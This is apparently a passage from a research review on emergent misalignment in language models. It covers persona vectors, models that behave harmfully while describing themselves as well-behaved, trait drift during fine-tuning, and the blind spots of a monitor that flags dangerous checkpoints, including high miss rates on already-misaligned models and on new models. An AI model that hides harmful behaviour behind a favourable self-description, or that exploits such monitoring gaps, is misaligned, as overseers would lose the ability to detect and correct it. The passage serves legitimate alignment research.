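Differences in training data explain only part of the conflict. Profanity and insecure code are unlike medical advice, so low cosines there are compatible with the high ones that Soligo and colleagues found. But Hunter also separates medical advice from finance and sports, which Soligo and colleagues found to be closely aligned. Two other comparisons support the closer alignment. Li and colleagues found a high cosine between medical and financial advice in Olmo, and Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 among the three subjects in Qwen 2.5 32B.

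The choice of layer may account for Hunter's result. Hunter took each vector from the layer where steering worked best, which varied slightly between models. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions in the base model Hunter used turn abruptly at one attention layer. A vector from just before that layer could therefore have a low cosine with one from just after it, even if both represent the same trait. Weckauff and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing directions at matching layers and averaging the cosines. Recomputing Hunter's fifteen cosines at one common layer would be an easy way to test this explanation.

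The direction researchers find also depends on what they subtract. Taking the difference between harmful and harmless answers from one fine-tuned model leaves out much of what training changed in both kinds of answer. Taking the difference between the fine-tuned model and its original keeps all of those changes, including swearing, length and format, so it will tend to make a model trained on profanity look more distinct.

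Even a correctly measured cosine does not show whether two fine-tunes share a persona feature. Suppose that training moves each model by an amount s along a shared direction and an amount t along a direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles. The cosine between the two total shifts is

cos = s² / (s² + t²)

The cosine is 0.8 when s = 2 and t = 1, and 0.2 when s = 1 and t = 2, even though both pairs of models contain the same shared feature. The findings of Wang and colleagues are therefore compatible with high cosines among similar advice datasets and low ones between advice and code. The formula doesn't identify the shared feature, which could be malice or a habit that comes with a certain kind of training data.

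To separate the effects of the data's subject and format, researchers would have to train the same base model on each combination of the two. Li and colleagues made a start by rewriting datasets, and the change of format alone reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Format therefore affects how much misalignment appears as well as which direction it takes.

### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

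A persona in the ordinary sense should show in more than one kind of behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in emergent misalignment, a model acquires such a character. In its experiments, training a model on an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training on incorrect answers, and largely preserved the model's abilities. However, its evidence from persona vectors is only correlational.

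Weckauff and colleagues tested whether misaligned models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model 350 questions about subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities. They also showed the models descriptions of two AI systems, one well-behaved and one badly behaved, and asked which one they resembled.

Models trained on financial, sports or medical advice chose the badly behaved system in 96–100% of trials, while models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas. Yet the security and legal models were among the most harmful. With ten attempts at each question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. The same split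 appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where coherent personas chose the bad description 76–95% of the time and inverted personas chose the good one 86–99% of the time.

In another test, each model was shown one of its own answers and an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked 99% of its harmful answers, while the insecure-code model picked only 14% of its harmful answers. These results don't show that the models recognised their own writing, because the alternative always had the opposite level of harm. A model could produce either pattern by consistently choosing the harmful option or the harmless one.

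The split coincides with the source of the data, since one research team made all three datasets in the coherent group and other teams made the rest. It does not follow the line between code and chat, because the legal and security data also consist of advice. A filter had removed overtly harmful answers from the legal and security data, which Vetter and colleagues also used. Models may learn to call themselves bad only when the training answers are noticeably bad, but Weckauff and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause open.

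The researchers offer an explanation based on the models' activations. In each model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless answers was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates bad from good self-assessments. But this was also true of the coherent models, so it can't by itself explain why the other three were inconsistent. The self-assessment direction may also represent little more than which label or number the model had just written, because the researchers averaged activations over the answer itself.

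An inverted persona, in which the model behaves harmfully but describes itself favourably, could still be a persona, since a con artist would also claim to be honest. To support that reading, researchers would need evidence that the model conceals its behaviour for a reason, and a fixed preference for the nicer description is not enough. For trait structure, the safer conclusion is that harmful conduct and a bad self-image can change separately. A questionnaire would detect the change in the financial model and largely miss it in the legal one.

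### A weaker grip on every persona

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training might also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. They had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, ten times per question. They compared the original models with versions trained on either insecure or secure code.

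After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure repeatability as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions. It fell by 75% on average after insecure training and by 60% after secure training, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the loss.

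A general loss of ability is an unlikely cause. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task that also required a one-number answer. A Big Five questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o. When the training data was bad medical, financial and sports advice, some effects were much smaller, and the differences between personas grew by only 4–16%.

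"Collapse" may be too strong a word for this, because the spread between personas grew by 70% on average after training on insecure code. If the personas were merging, their average answers should have become more alike. The pattern looks more like a loss of nuance, in which a mildly traditional character and a strict one both give the maximum score and their opposites give the minimum. A new tendency to choose extreme numbers would produce much of the same result.

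The activations give modest support to the stronger claim. For 1,000 personas in Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variation effectively occupies:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. PR is 10 if there are ten equal variances, and close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest. Moving every persona by the same amount towards villainy would leave PR unchanged. At the last layer, PR fell by 10.5% after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra change was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had a single training run.

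Their most useful result for the persona question is that models trained on insecure code still gave high scores to care and fairness when asked about morality without a role. The original models gave both low scores when they played explicitly toxic characters. This agrees with the inverted persona that Weckauff and colleagues found after the same kind of training, and it makes it less plausible that training on insecure code, in particular, switches a model completely to a villain persona.

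### An explanation without personas

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the geometry of features alone. A model can represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, one of the autoencoders that Vetter and colleagues used has about 131,000 features for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so strengthening one also affects others.

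Suppose that training adds an amount a along a feature with unit direction u, such as one for careless medical claims. The activation then moves along a toxic feature with unit direction v by

a(u·v) = a cos(u, v)

If the toxic feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction in which fine-tuning pushes the model, it receives 30% of the push, even though fitting the data doesn't require it. This can happen without the model inferring anything about the assistant's character. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that data whose features lie close to toxic ones is more likely to cause emergent misalignment, and used this closeness to filter training data.

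The superposition account easily explains several kinds of misalignment, since the features that each dataset strengthens have their own neighbours. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that harm is greatest on prompts near the training data. This account can be compatible with the persona account. Features may lie close together because the same characters display them in the training text, in which case the geometry is how the model stores its knowledge of personas. Both accounts then predict that training on bad medical advice will strengthen a toxic feature.

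Training on one persona feature may strengthen another because the two overlap in superposition, or because the model has learned which traits go together in people. To test this, researchers could search an autoencoder's dictionary for pairs of features that overlap for no reason to do with character, then fine-tune on data that activates only one of each pair. If the other feature strengthens in proportion to their cosine similarity, superposition is enough to explain the spread. If the effect appears only between features that belong to the same sort of person, the model is probably using what it knows about people.

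## Whether the structure survives pretraining, post-training and harmful fine-tuning

Training can make a model behave worse by shifting it from one character it represents to another, or by changing how it represents those characters. The trait structure is stable if "evil" and "rude" are related in the same way before and after fine-tuning, even if the model has moved closer to both. If fine-tuning brings "evil" close to "confident", the structure has changed, and a persona vector from the original model may no longer measure the same trait.

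Comparing each trait's direction before and after training is not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose two directions start at right angles and, after training, each has a cosine of 0.9 with its original. Each has turned by about 26 degrees. If they turned towards each other, the angle between them is now about 38 degrees and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.78. Conversely, if training rotates all the directions together, each one can end up far from where it started while the angles between them stay the same.

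### Four traits from early pretraining to the finished model

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout pretraining. A base model does not follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote descriptions of a man called Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other. The model then continued sentences about what Alex would do in situations such as finding a lost wallet. A judge model filtered the continuations, and the researchers took the difference in mean activations between the two versions, as usual.

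The method first worked after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier, but the method could not have found them because it needs coherent text, which the first checkpoints could not produce. Steering with the real vectors changed trait ratings three to ten times as much as steering with random vectors of the same length or vectors from shuffled labels, which had almost no effect. Of the four traits, evil was close to its full strength almost at once, while humour was hardly steerable even at the end of pretraining.

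The researchers then used vectors from pretraining to steer the finished chat model. Post-training had three stages: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Vectors from early in pretraining still worked after all three stages, and later ones generally worked better. The effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly during preference training. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the persona directions and post-training changes how strongly the model expresses them. This directly supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training draws on characters from pretraining.

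A second open model, Apertus-8B, supports the conclusion less well. Its first available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had usable vectors, and most early vectors also steered the finished chat model. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. The evil direction that steers the chat model seems to have formed late, or post-training made the earlier version ineffective.

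### How an early vector can work and still point elsewhere

In OLMo, the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. At a cosine of 0.3, an early vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.3 along the final vector and one of length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 perpendicular to it. Steering with the early vector might work only through the smaller component, but the larger one might also contain a version of the trait that the final vector misses. Steering the finished model with the larger component alone would test this.

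Some of the change probably comes from the text and not from the model's representation of the trait, since early and late checkpoints produce different continuations. The way a model expresses a trait affects the vector. The researchers extracted evil vectors from dialogues, short stories and descriptions of Alex, all at the end of pretraining, and the three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Yet vectors from one format generally worked in the others. Running both checkpoints on the same text would remove this source of difference. Lu and colleagues did this for Gemma's base and chat versions, and vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. That figure overstates how similar the role representations are, because role vectors are plain averages and include everything the answers have in common.

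The content of the traits changed too. A judge model sorted OLMo's evil continuations by motive and found that sadism, or harm done for pleasure, became more common early in pretraining. Sycophantic continuations became less likely to use indirectness to avoid a problem. Apertus showed the same rise in sadism but not the decline in indirectness. "Evil" vectors from early and late checkpoints therefore measure slightly different things, much as a questionnaire item can mean different things to two groups of people.

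There is much less evidence about how traits relate to each other during pretraining. The researchers drew all the vectors on a two-dimensional plot that preserves the distances between them as far as possible. The traits were already separated at the first usable checkpoints, and evil and impoliteness then moved in parallel, which suggests that their relation stayed roughly constant. But four traits give only six pairs to compare, and a flat plot distorts distances between vectors with thousands of coordinates. Researchers could run a much better test on OLMo's public checkpoints by extracting vectors for a few hundred traits at each checkpoint, computing the cosine between every pair, and correlating these cosines across checkpoints.

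### Personality directions after harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is a shorter and more targeted change than pretraining. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, examines how it affects the relations between traits. The paper maps directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and traits more specific to language models, such as evil and sycophancy, in aligned models and in misaligned fine-tunes of the same models. It reports that the geometry of these directions was highly stable.

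We should expect some stability, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Light fine-tuning on cooking recipes would probably preserve most of the trait structure too. The relevant test for misalignment is whether harmful training distorts the structure more than harmless training of the same length.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the geometry that the structure survives fine-tuning. Aneja and colleagues used unadjusted vectors from the original chat model to control misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had given the model a new representation of good and bad character, the old vectors should have lost much of their effect. Wang and colleagues also found that training a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. So little data could plausibly shift a model back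 within an existing trait structure, but it is unlikely to rebuild a damaged one.

Aneja and colleagues worked with the evil vector and with a "semantic valence vector", meant to capture how socially good or bad a character is. Removing such a direction raised misalignment above 40% and amplifying it reduced misalignment below 3%, which looks backwards at first. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, made models more evil by adding an evil vector.

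The results are compatible if amplifying means enlarging the component that an activation already has. For a direction v of length 1, this changes the activation h to

h′ = h + (k − 1)(h·v)v

Setting k = 0 removes the component along v, and setting k = 2 doubles it. Suppose that v points towards evil and that an ordinary answer has a projection of −4, on the harmless side. Removing the component raises the projection to 0, which is closer to evil, and doubling it lowers the projection to −8. On this account, the model avoids harm partly by keeping its projection negative, so removing the component also removes a safeguard. Removing a direction found in a misaligned model, however, has often made the model less harmful, as in the experiments on bad medical advice. The two kinds of direction may therefore affect behaviour differently even when both have a label like "misaligned".

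### One main direction of drift

Stable trait directions can be used to track how a model's activations shift during fine-tuning. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted the directions once, before fine-tuning, and took each activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. This avoided the missing data that resulted when gpt-oss-20b refused to act evil.

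During fine-tuning they regularly gave the model 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations. The drift on a trait is the change in the projection of this average onto the trait's direction:

drift on trait t = (h̄ now − h̄ before) · d_t

Seven such numbers describe how far the model has moved and which way. This method cannot detect a change in the trait structure itself, because it keeps the directions fixed.

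Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some answers to harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. Three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset gave 48 final positions. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance among them. Harmlessness and helpfulness had the largest weights on this axis (0.60 and 0.52), followed by honesty (0.30), while power-seeking and confidence had weights of about −0.3. Fine-tuning generally moved models towards lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking.

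The axis was similar in the four models. When it was computed separately for each model, its cosine with the shared axis was 0.96 for Gemma, 0.91 for Llama, 0.86 for Mistral and 0.81 for Qwen. These cosines are meaningful even though the models' activations have different coordinates, because each axis is a list of weights on the same seven traits. Leaving out any one dataset barely changed the shared axis (cosines of at least 0.989), and LoRA adapters of very different sizes gave similar results.

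### How much of the axis comes from overlapping traits

Overlap between the seven directions could create a dominant axis by itself. If two trait directions had a cosine of 0.5, even random drift would produce a correlation of 0.5 between models' drifts on the two traits, and the first principal component would explain (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75% of the variance. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility do tend to point the same way, and away from the other three.

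Nghiem and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's drift with a random movement of the same size. The first component then explained up to 54.5% of the variance (the 95th percentile), so the real figure of 78.6% is well above chance, although random drift could produce much of it. They also transformed the seven coordinates to remove the overlap. The main axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variance within each model, but only 56.9% when they pooled the models. Each model therefore drifts mostly along one line, but the direction of that line varies between models more than the 78.6% figure suggests.

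A third check, which ignores the traits and runs a PCA on the full activations, is weaker than it looks. Each model had twelve runs, three for each dataset, and the random comparison gave every run its own direction. But runs on the same data with different seeds naturally move in similar directions. If the three largest random movements shared one direction, the first component could be up to about three times as large:

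| Model | First component, real drift | Random directions, 95th percentile | Three times the random figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 50.2% | 12.8% | 38% |
| Mistral | 36.9% | 12.8% | 38% |
| Qwen | 55.4% | 21.7% | 65% |
| Gemma | 77.9% | 24.2% | 73% |

The real figures are close to those in the last column, so this check could succeed even if the four datasets had nothing in common. The axis barely changes when a whole dataset is left out, which is better evidence that it is shared.

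### The same distance with different behaviour

In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice. Both movements had a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis, but the harmful runs went further. The axis therefore measures more than malice. It may partly measure departure from the default assistant, which is designed to be helpful, harmless and honest. Comparing it with the Assistant Axis in the same models would test this. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless and harmful training differed in direction as well as distance.

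Distance along the main axis can also be a misleading measure of how misaligned a model is. Two Llama runs ended equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. Their profiles across the seven traits differed. This comparison is not decisive, because code and advice differ in format as well as in harm, and either difference could explain the profiles.

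Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison on extreme sports. For each reckless answer in an existing dataset, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to the same prompt, and they trained separate models on the two sets. The models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, and those trained on safe answers did so at most 0.5% of the time. Yet the safe model drifted 72% as far as the reckless one in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. A good part of the drift must come from what the two datasets share, such as the topic and the first-person style.

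To see whether the full profile could separate harmful from harmless drift, Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model for each language model. It predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from datasets it had not seen:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
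| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Position on the main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| An evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Seven directions for style and tone, such as formality, warmth and humour, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions matters. In the sports experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. The information that separates harmful from harmless training therefore lies partly off the main axis, which is evidence against the idea that a single dimension captures everything fine-tuning does to character.

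These results fit a few overlapping dimensions, arranged a little differently in each model, and do not show that models have seven separate traits. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together produced the same alarms as all seven traits, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The most useful traits also differed between models, with a median rank correlation of 0.04 between their orderings of the seven.

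The monitor also needs training examples of the right severity. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt it without harmful-advice data, it missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from advice datasets. When they also left out the reckless sports data, it missed 68%, because this left almost no dangerous training examples for three of the four models. The monitor gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

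### The assistant and the other roles

Fixed directions cannot show whether fine-tuning moves only the assistant or every character a model can play. In August 2026, researchers examined this by extracting role vectors before and after fine-tuning, for 48 to 200 roles per model family. They distinguished two ways a model could become misaligned. In "persona corruption", every role becomes worse, so the model gives harmful advice even when playing a teacher or doctor. In "role miscasting", the roles stay the same, but the model plays a bad one when it should play the assistant.

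Most of the movement was a single shift common to all the roles. If every role vector r moves by the same amount s, the difference between any two roles does not change:

(r₁ + s) − (r₂ + s) = r₁ − r₂

A shared shift of any size therefore leaves the structure intact. It is also poor evidence of corruption, because a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned shifted in the same way. This agrees with what Nghiem and colleagues found for mathematics and safe sports advice.

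The default assistant moved away from the Assistant end of the axis, and it moved more than the typical role did. In every family, this gap was larger in the more misaligned models, which fits miscasting. Models that were harmful more often when answering as themselves were also not clearly harmful more often when playing assigned roles, which fits miscasting too. But each family had only three to five fine-tunes, and only the Qwen family had enough for a significance test. Asking a model to play a role also changes its behaviour, which could hide some corruption.

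Fine-tuning moved the whole set of roles, moved the assistant further, and somewhat changed the roles' positions relative to one another. After the researchers subtracted the shared shift, one direction accounted for 17% to 54% of the remaining movement, compared with 1% to 3% for random movements. The roles also spread over more dimensions after every fine-tune, including the harmless ones. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen family but not reliably in Llama, so the part of the movement that affects behaviour may differ between models.

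### Which comparisons remain valid after training

The evidence supports configural invariance, the loosest level of invariance, between a model and its fine-tunes. The same traits and roles keep roughly the same arrangement, and fine-tuning can fairly be described as moving the model within it. The claim is weaker for pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished model, but only four traits are available to show how the arrangement develops.

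Metric invariance would require that moving a given distance along an axis change behaviour by the same amount in every model. The main axis fails this test even within Llama, where two fine-tunes at the same distance along it differed sevenfold in how often they gave misaligned answers. Individual traits might do better, but testing this would require rating the behaviour associated with each trait in every fine-tune, rather than using one overall misalignment score.

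Alarm thresholds depend on scalar invariance, the strictest level, and they transfer poorly. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors built on LoRA runs to the same models after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The monitors still ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one about 93% of the time, but at the old threshold they missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. Results varied even more between models. A monitor built on the four smaller models flagged every dangerous checkpoint in Microsoft's Phi-4 but none in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, although one of the four was a smaller Qwen 2.5. Rebuilding the monitor with data from the larger Qwen reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

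The original monitor never raised an alarm when fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned. It measures movement from the start of training, so it can miss harm that was already present. After the researchers recalibrated it, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%, including those that should have counted as safe.

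## Factor analysis of weights trained on single traits

The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues relied on seven traits chosen in advance. A more open approach is to fine-tune a model on many traits, one at a time, and see how the weight changes group together. Each fine-tune produces a LoRA adapter, so each trait corresponds to a change ΔW = BA in the model's weight matrices. If training on "kind" changes the weights much as training on "warm" does, the two changes will have a high cosine similarity. Researchers can also add a change back to the model at any strength and see what it does.

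### Adapters for the Big Five

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each adapter, a teacher model received a description of a character high or low in one trait and unchanged in the other four. It answered questions as that character and as the opposite character. The student model learned to prefer the first character's answers, then to imitate its own in-character reflections and conversations.

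In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most thoroughly tested model, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other. An adapter's strength can be changed by multiplying it by a number k, which makes the model's weights W + kΔW. Larger values of k generally produced more of the trait, and negative values reversed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B tends to become frustrated with impossible puzzles, and inverting a high-neuroticism adapter had a similar effect to using an adapter trained for low neuroticism.

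Adding two adapters roughly combined their effects. With both a high-extraversion and a low-conscientiousness adapter, Llama scored about the same on each of these traits as it did with that trait's adapter alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

Some of the change came from the training procedure itself. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter on a description that asked for no change in any of the Big Five. This adapter made Llama more likely to apologise when a user wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did.

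They also looked for traits that nobody had named in advance. They collected 2,500 conversations between Llama and a simulated user, who played one of 25 types of person. At the end of each conversation, they asked Llama 72 two-option questions. A factor analysis of the answers gave four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. None is one of the Big Five, and they look more like the factors Contreras found with questions about assistants. The analysis compared conversations with a single model, so the factors may describe how Llama adapts to its users more than a stable character. The factors partly reappeared in other models. An adapter trained to raise initiative did so, but the one trained to lower it worked less well, and both lowered epistemic caution.

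### 134 traits in one model

Ten adapters are too few for a useful factor analysis, so an independent researcher trained 134, one for each trait, on Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model. The results are in *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a working draft from the persona-curvature wiki. The draft lists several experiments as still running. Anthropic's Claude compiled the wiki from the project's files and conversations.

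The traits are Goldberg's 100 marker adjectives and 34 more from a lexicon of 2,818 words. For each adjective, a teacher model wrote a description of a character with that trait and then pairs of answers to 445 prompts. In each pair, one answer came from that character and the other from a character at the opposite extreme. Training raised the probability of the first answer relative to the second. All the adapters were trained on the same prompts and from the same random starting values, so neither could create differences between traits.

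To compare two adapters, the researcher computed the inner product of their weight changes:

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Each pair of round brackets holds a 64 × 64 matrix, so the calculation avoids building the full weight changes, which have millions of entries. Summing over the 248 weight matrices that an adapter changes and dividing by the product of the two adapters' lengths gives a cosine. The factor analysis uses the 134 × 134 table of cosines in place of a correlation matrix.

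Adjectives for the same end of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.24, and adjectives for opposite ends −0.08. The training data partly build in this opposition, because the rejected answers for "kind" resemble the preferred answers for "unkind". A second stage trained the model to imitate its own in-character conversations, without rejected answers. The adapters from that stage had an average cosine of +0.12 for opposite ends. Similarly, Baines and colleagues found that their main components placed opposite adapters on opposite sides of the original model only when the teacher had written both answers.

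### Five factors or nine

The researcher removed what all the adapters had in common, extracted five factors and rotated them, allowing them to correlate. Personality in weight space's *Explore the chart*, a page on the project's companion site, gives the congruence (φ) of each factor with every Big Five trait:

| Factor | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Intellect |
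| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Competence | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Fearful withdrawal (scored in reverse) | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Arousal | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| Imagination | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Each factor is compared with an ideal pattern in which a trait's own adjectives load at +1 or −1 and all others at 0. Every φ value is below the usual cut-off of 0.85. Because φ is a cosine, its square is the share of a factor's squared loadings that follow the ideal pattern. For a factor's best match, that share is 47% for imagination and only 16% for fearful withdrawal.

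Fearful withdrawal and arousal both mix extraversion with emotional stability. If the two sets of loadings are roughly at right angles, rotating the axes by about 36 degrees in their shared plane would raise the matches to about 0.63 for extraversion and 0.53 for emotional stability. The position of the axes therefore explains some of the shortfall, but even after this rotation the matches would be well below 0.85.

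The researcher also trained ten adapters from the Big Five descriptions of Baines and colleagues and placed them among the 134. For every trait except neuroticism, the high and low adapters lay towards opposite ends of the expected factor. The high neuroticism adapter was closest to fearful withdrawal and the low one to a lack of arousal, so the two did not form one dimension.

The researcher chose to extract five factors for comparison with the Big Five, though parallel analysis suggested nine. That result depends on an assumed number of cases, because the cosines are sums over weights that are far from independent of one another. According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram*, parallel analysis retains five factors for 150 cases, nine for 1,528 (a figure taken from an earlier experiment) and 14 for 20,000. The five factors explain 32% of the variance in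 an average adapter, and the rest is specific to single traits, shared in smaller groups, or noise.

There is little sign of one dominant dimension. Before rotation, the two largest eigenvalues were 16.6 and 14.3 out of 134, or 12% and 11% of the variance. After rotation, no two factors correlated above 0.28, so the factor correlations show no strong general factor either. Nghiem and colleagues found a much more dominant axis, but they compared fine-tunes on only four datasets, three of them harmful. Here the researcher chose traits to cover the whole vocabulary of personality.

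### What the controls rule out

*Factor analysis of the null arms*, a page in the persona-curvature wiki, describes two sets of control adapters. In the shuffled set, half of each trait's pairs had the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so the data favoured neither character. Parallel analysis found no factors in this set at 1,528 cases. In the permuted set, each trait name received another trait's data, so the adapter named "active", for example, learned to be thrifty. Eight factors appeared, but the highest φ with any Big Five pattern was 0.24. When the researcher relabelled these adapters by the data they had learned from, the original five factors returned with φ between 0.98 and 1.00. These high values are weaker evidence than they appear, because the relabelled adapters had the same data and random seed as the originals.

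The researcher first trained the controls with a slightly different objective from the main adapters, but later noticed the difference and retrained both sets. The persona-curvature wiki's *The null control arms* reports almost identical results for the main tests.

A third check retrained adapters for 40 traits from a second random start. *Weight-space geometry* reports a cosine of 0.018 between matching adapters, which is about what the new start should produce. Each adapter works within a random set of 64 directions out of 2,560, and two such sets overlap by 64/2,560, or 2.5%, so the cosine would be only about 0.025 even if both runs learned exactly the same thing. The two tables of cosines, however, correlated at 0.997, and each retrained adapter was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133.

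So the factors come from what the adapters learned, not from the trait names or the random start. But these controls can't show whether the factors come from the model or from the training text. Swapping half the answers removes the contrast between characters from the text too. Permuting the labels keeps each adapter paired with its text, and the second random start used the same text as the first.

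### The same arrangement in prompted activations

The weights can be compared with activations, which require no training on the answers. The researcher gave the original Qwen3.5-4B each trait's description as a system prompt, averaged its activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt. A factor analysis of the weights and the corresponding analysis of the activations each gave every trait a position in five dimensions. The researcher then used orthogonal Procrustes analysis to rotate one set of positions onto the other.

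The fit explained 74% of the variance (a Procrustes R² of 0.74), compared with 4% when the researcher shuffled the trait names. A rotation is unlikely to produce such a fit by chance with 134 traits in only five dimensions. The factors also matched one to one without rotation, with correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the others.

Training and prompting also moved the activations in related directions. The average cosine between an adapter's shift and a prompt's shift was 0.60 when both were for the same trait and 0.34 when they were for different traits. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a trait reuses some of what a prompt for that trait activates, as the persona selection model would predict.

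The agreement between the weights and the activations is weaker evidence for a trait structure that belongs to the model, because both depend on the same trait descriptions. The teacher wrote the training answers from these descriptions, which later served as system prompts. Any overlap between two descriptions would therefore bring the two traits closer together in both. The draft proposes repeating the test with independent descriptions and new questions.

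### Weights compared with the training text

The strongest objection comes from the project's earlier run, described in the persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*. The researcher trained adapters for Goldberg's 100 adjectives on that smaller model and also recovered factors resembling the Big Five. The match was closer than in the later study, but the training recipes differ too much for a direct comparison.

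The researcher then left the trained model out altogether. A small sentence-embedding model, unrelated to Qwen, converted the training answers into vectors. For each trait, the researcher subtracted the average vector of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones, then ran the same factor analysis on the results:

| Big Five trait | φ from weights | φ from training text |
| --- | --- | --- |
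| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Intellect | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The weights did better than the text only on emotional stability, the trait for which Goldberg's list is least balanced (six adjectives for the stable end and 14 for the unstable end). The cosines from the weights correlated at 0.91 with those from the text. Adapters trained on the same text for a second model, Qwen3-4B, gave a mean φ of 0.74.

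Subtracting the rejected answers from the preferred ones was needed to reproduce the opposition between the two ends of a trait in the text. It lowered the cosine between adjectives for opposite ends from 0.79 to −0.25. The cosine was high with the preferred answers alone because they all read like those of a helpful assistant. The researcher had wrongly predicted that text could not reproduce this opposition.

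The simplest explanation is that the structure passed from the English trait vocabulary to the teacher model, then into its answers, and then into the weights. If so, a factor analysis of the adapters would mostly measure how the teacher writes different characters. In a later test, the researcher used the gradients from 40 of a trait's answer pairs to identify that trait's adapter among all 134, and succeeded every time, which also shows how closely the weights follow their data.

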